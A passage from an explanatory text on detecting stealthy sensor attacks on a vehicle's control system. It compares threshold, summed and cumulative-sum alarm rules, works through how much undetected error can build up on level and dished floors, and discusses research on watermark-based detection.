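| 1 hour | 0.084 m | 0.84 m |
| 1 day | 0.097 m | 0.97 m |

False alarms become 1,440 times rarer from the top row to the bottom, while the undetected growth rises by only about half. If the noise follows a bell curve, a developer therefore gives up little by choosing the rarer alarms. But even at the strictest setting, with one false alarm an hour, false readings could steer a vehicle with a metre of space on each side into the wall in about 1.5 seconds without exceeding the threshold.

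The measure also lets us compare alarm rules fairly. Suppose the monitor instead adds up the residuals over ten seconds and tests the sum once at the end. For one false alarm an hour, the limit on the sum is 0.60 metres, whereas the single-reading rule would allow 8.4 metres of growth in the same ten seconds. The sum works much better against a slow drift, but a fast drift would reach the wall before the first test. A cumulative sum avoids the wait because the monitor updates it at every reading.

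The plant can also limit the damage. On the dished floor, any hidden error would have to shrink by a tenth at each reading, so with a threshold of 0.084 metres the error can't exceed 0.84 metres, however long the attack lasts. On the level floor, the error can grow without limit. In 2018, Porter and colleagues estimated a similar measure for a simulated plant that settles by itself, the size of the region that the error in the monitor's estimate of the plant's state could reach without an alarm.

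At equal false-alarm rates, this region was about as large with a watermark as with conventional detectors. That fits the theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues, since a watermark helps detect more kinds of attack but doesn't necessarily reduce the damage from the worst one. The comparison covers false-alarm rates from 1 to 30 per cent per reading, far above what a working vehicle could accept, so the ranking might differ at practical rates.
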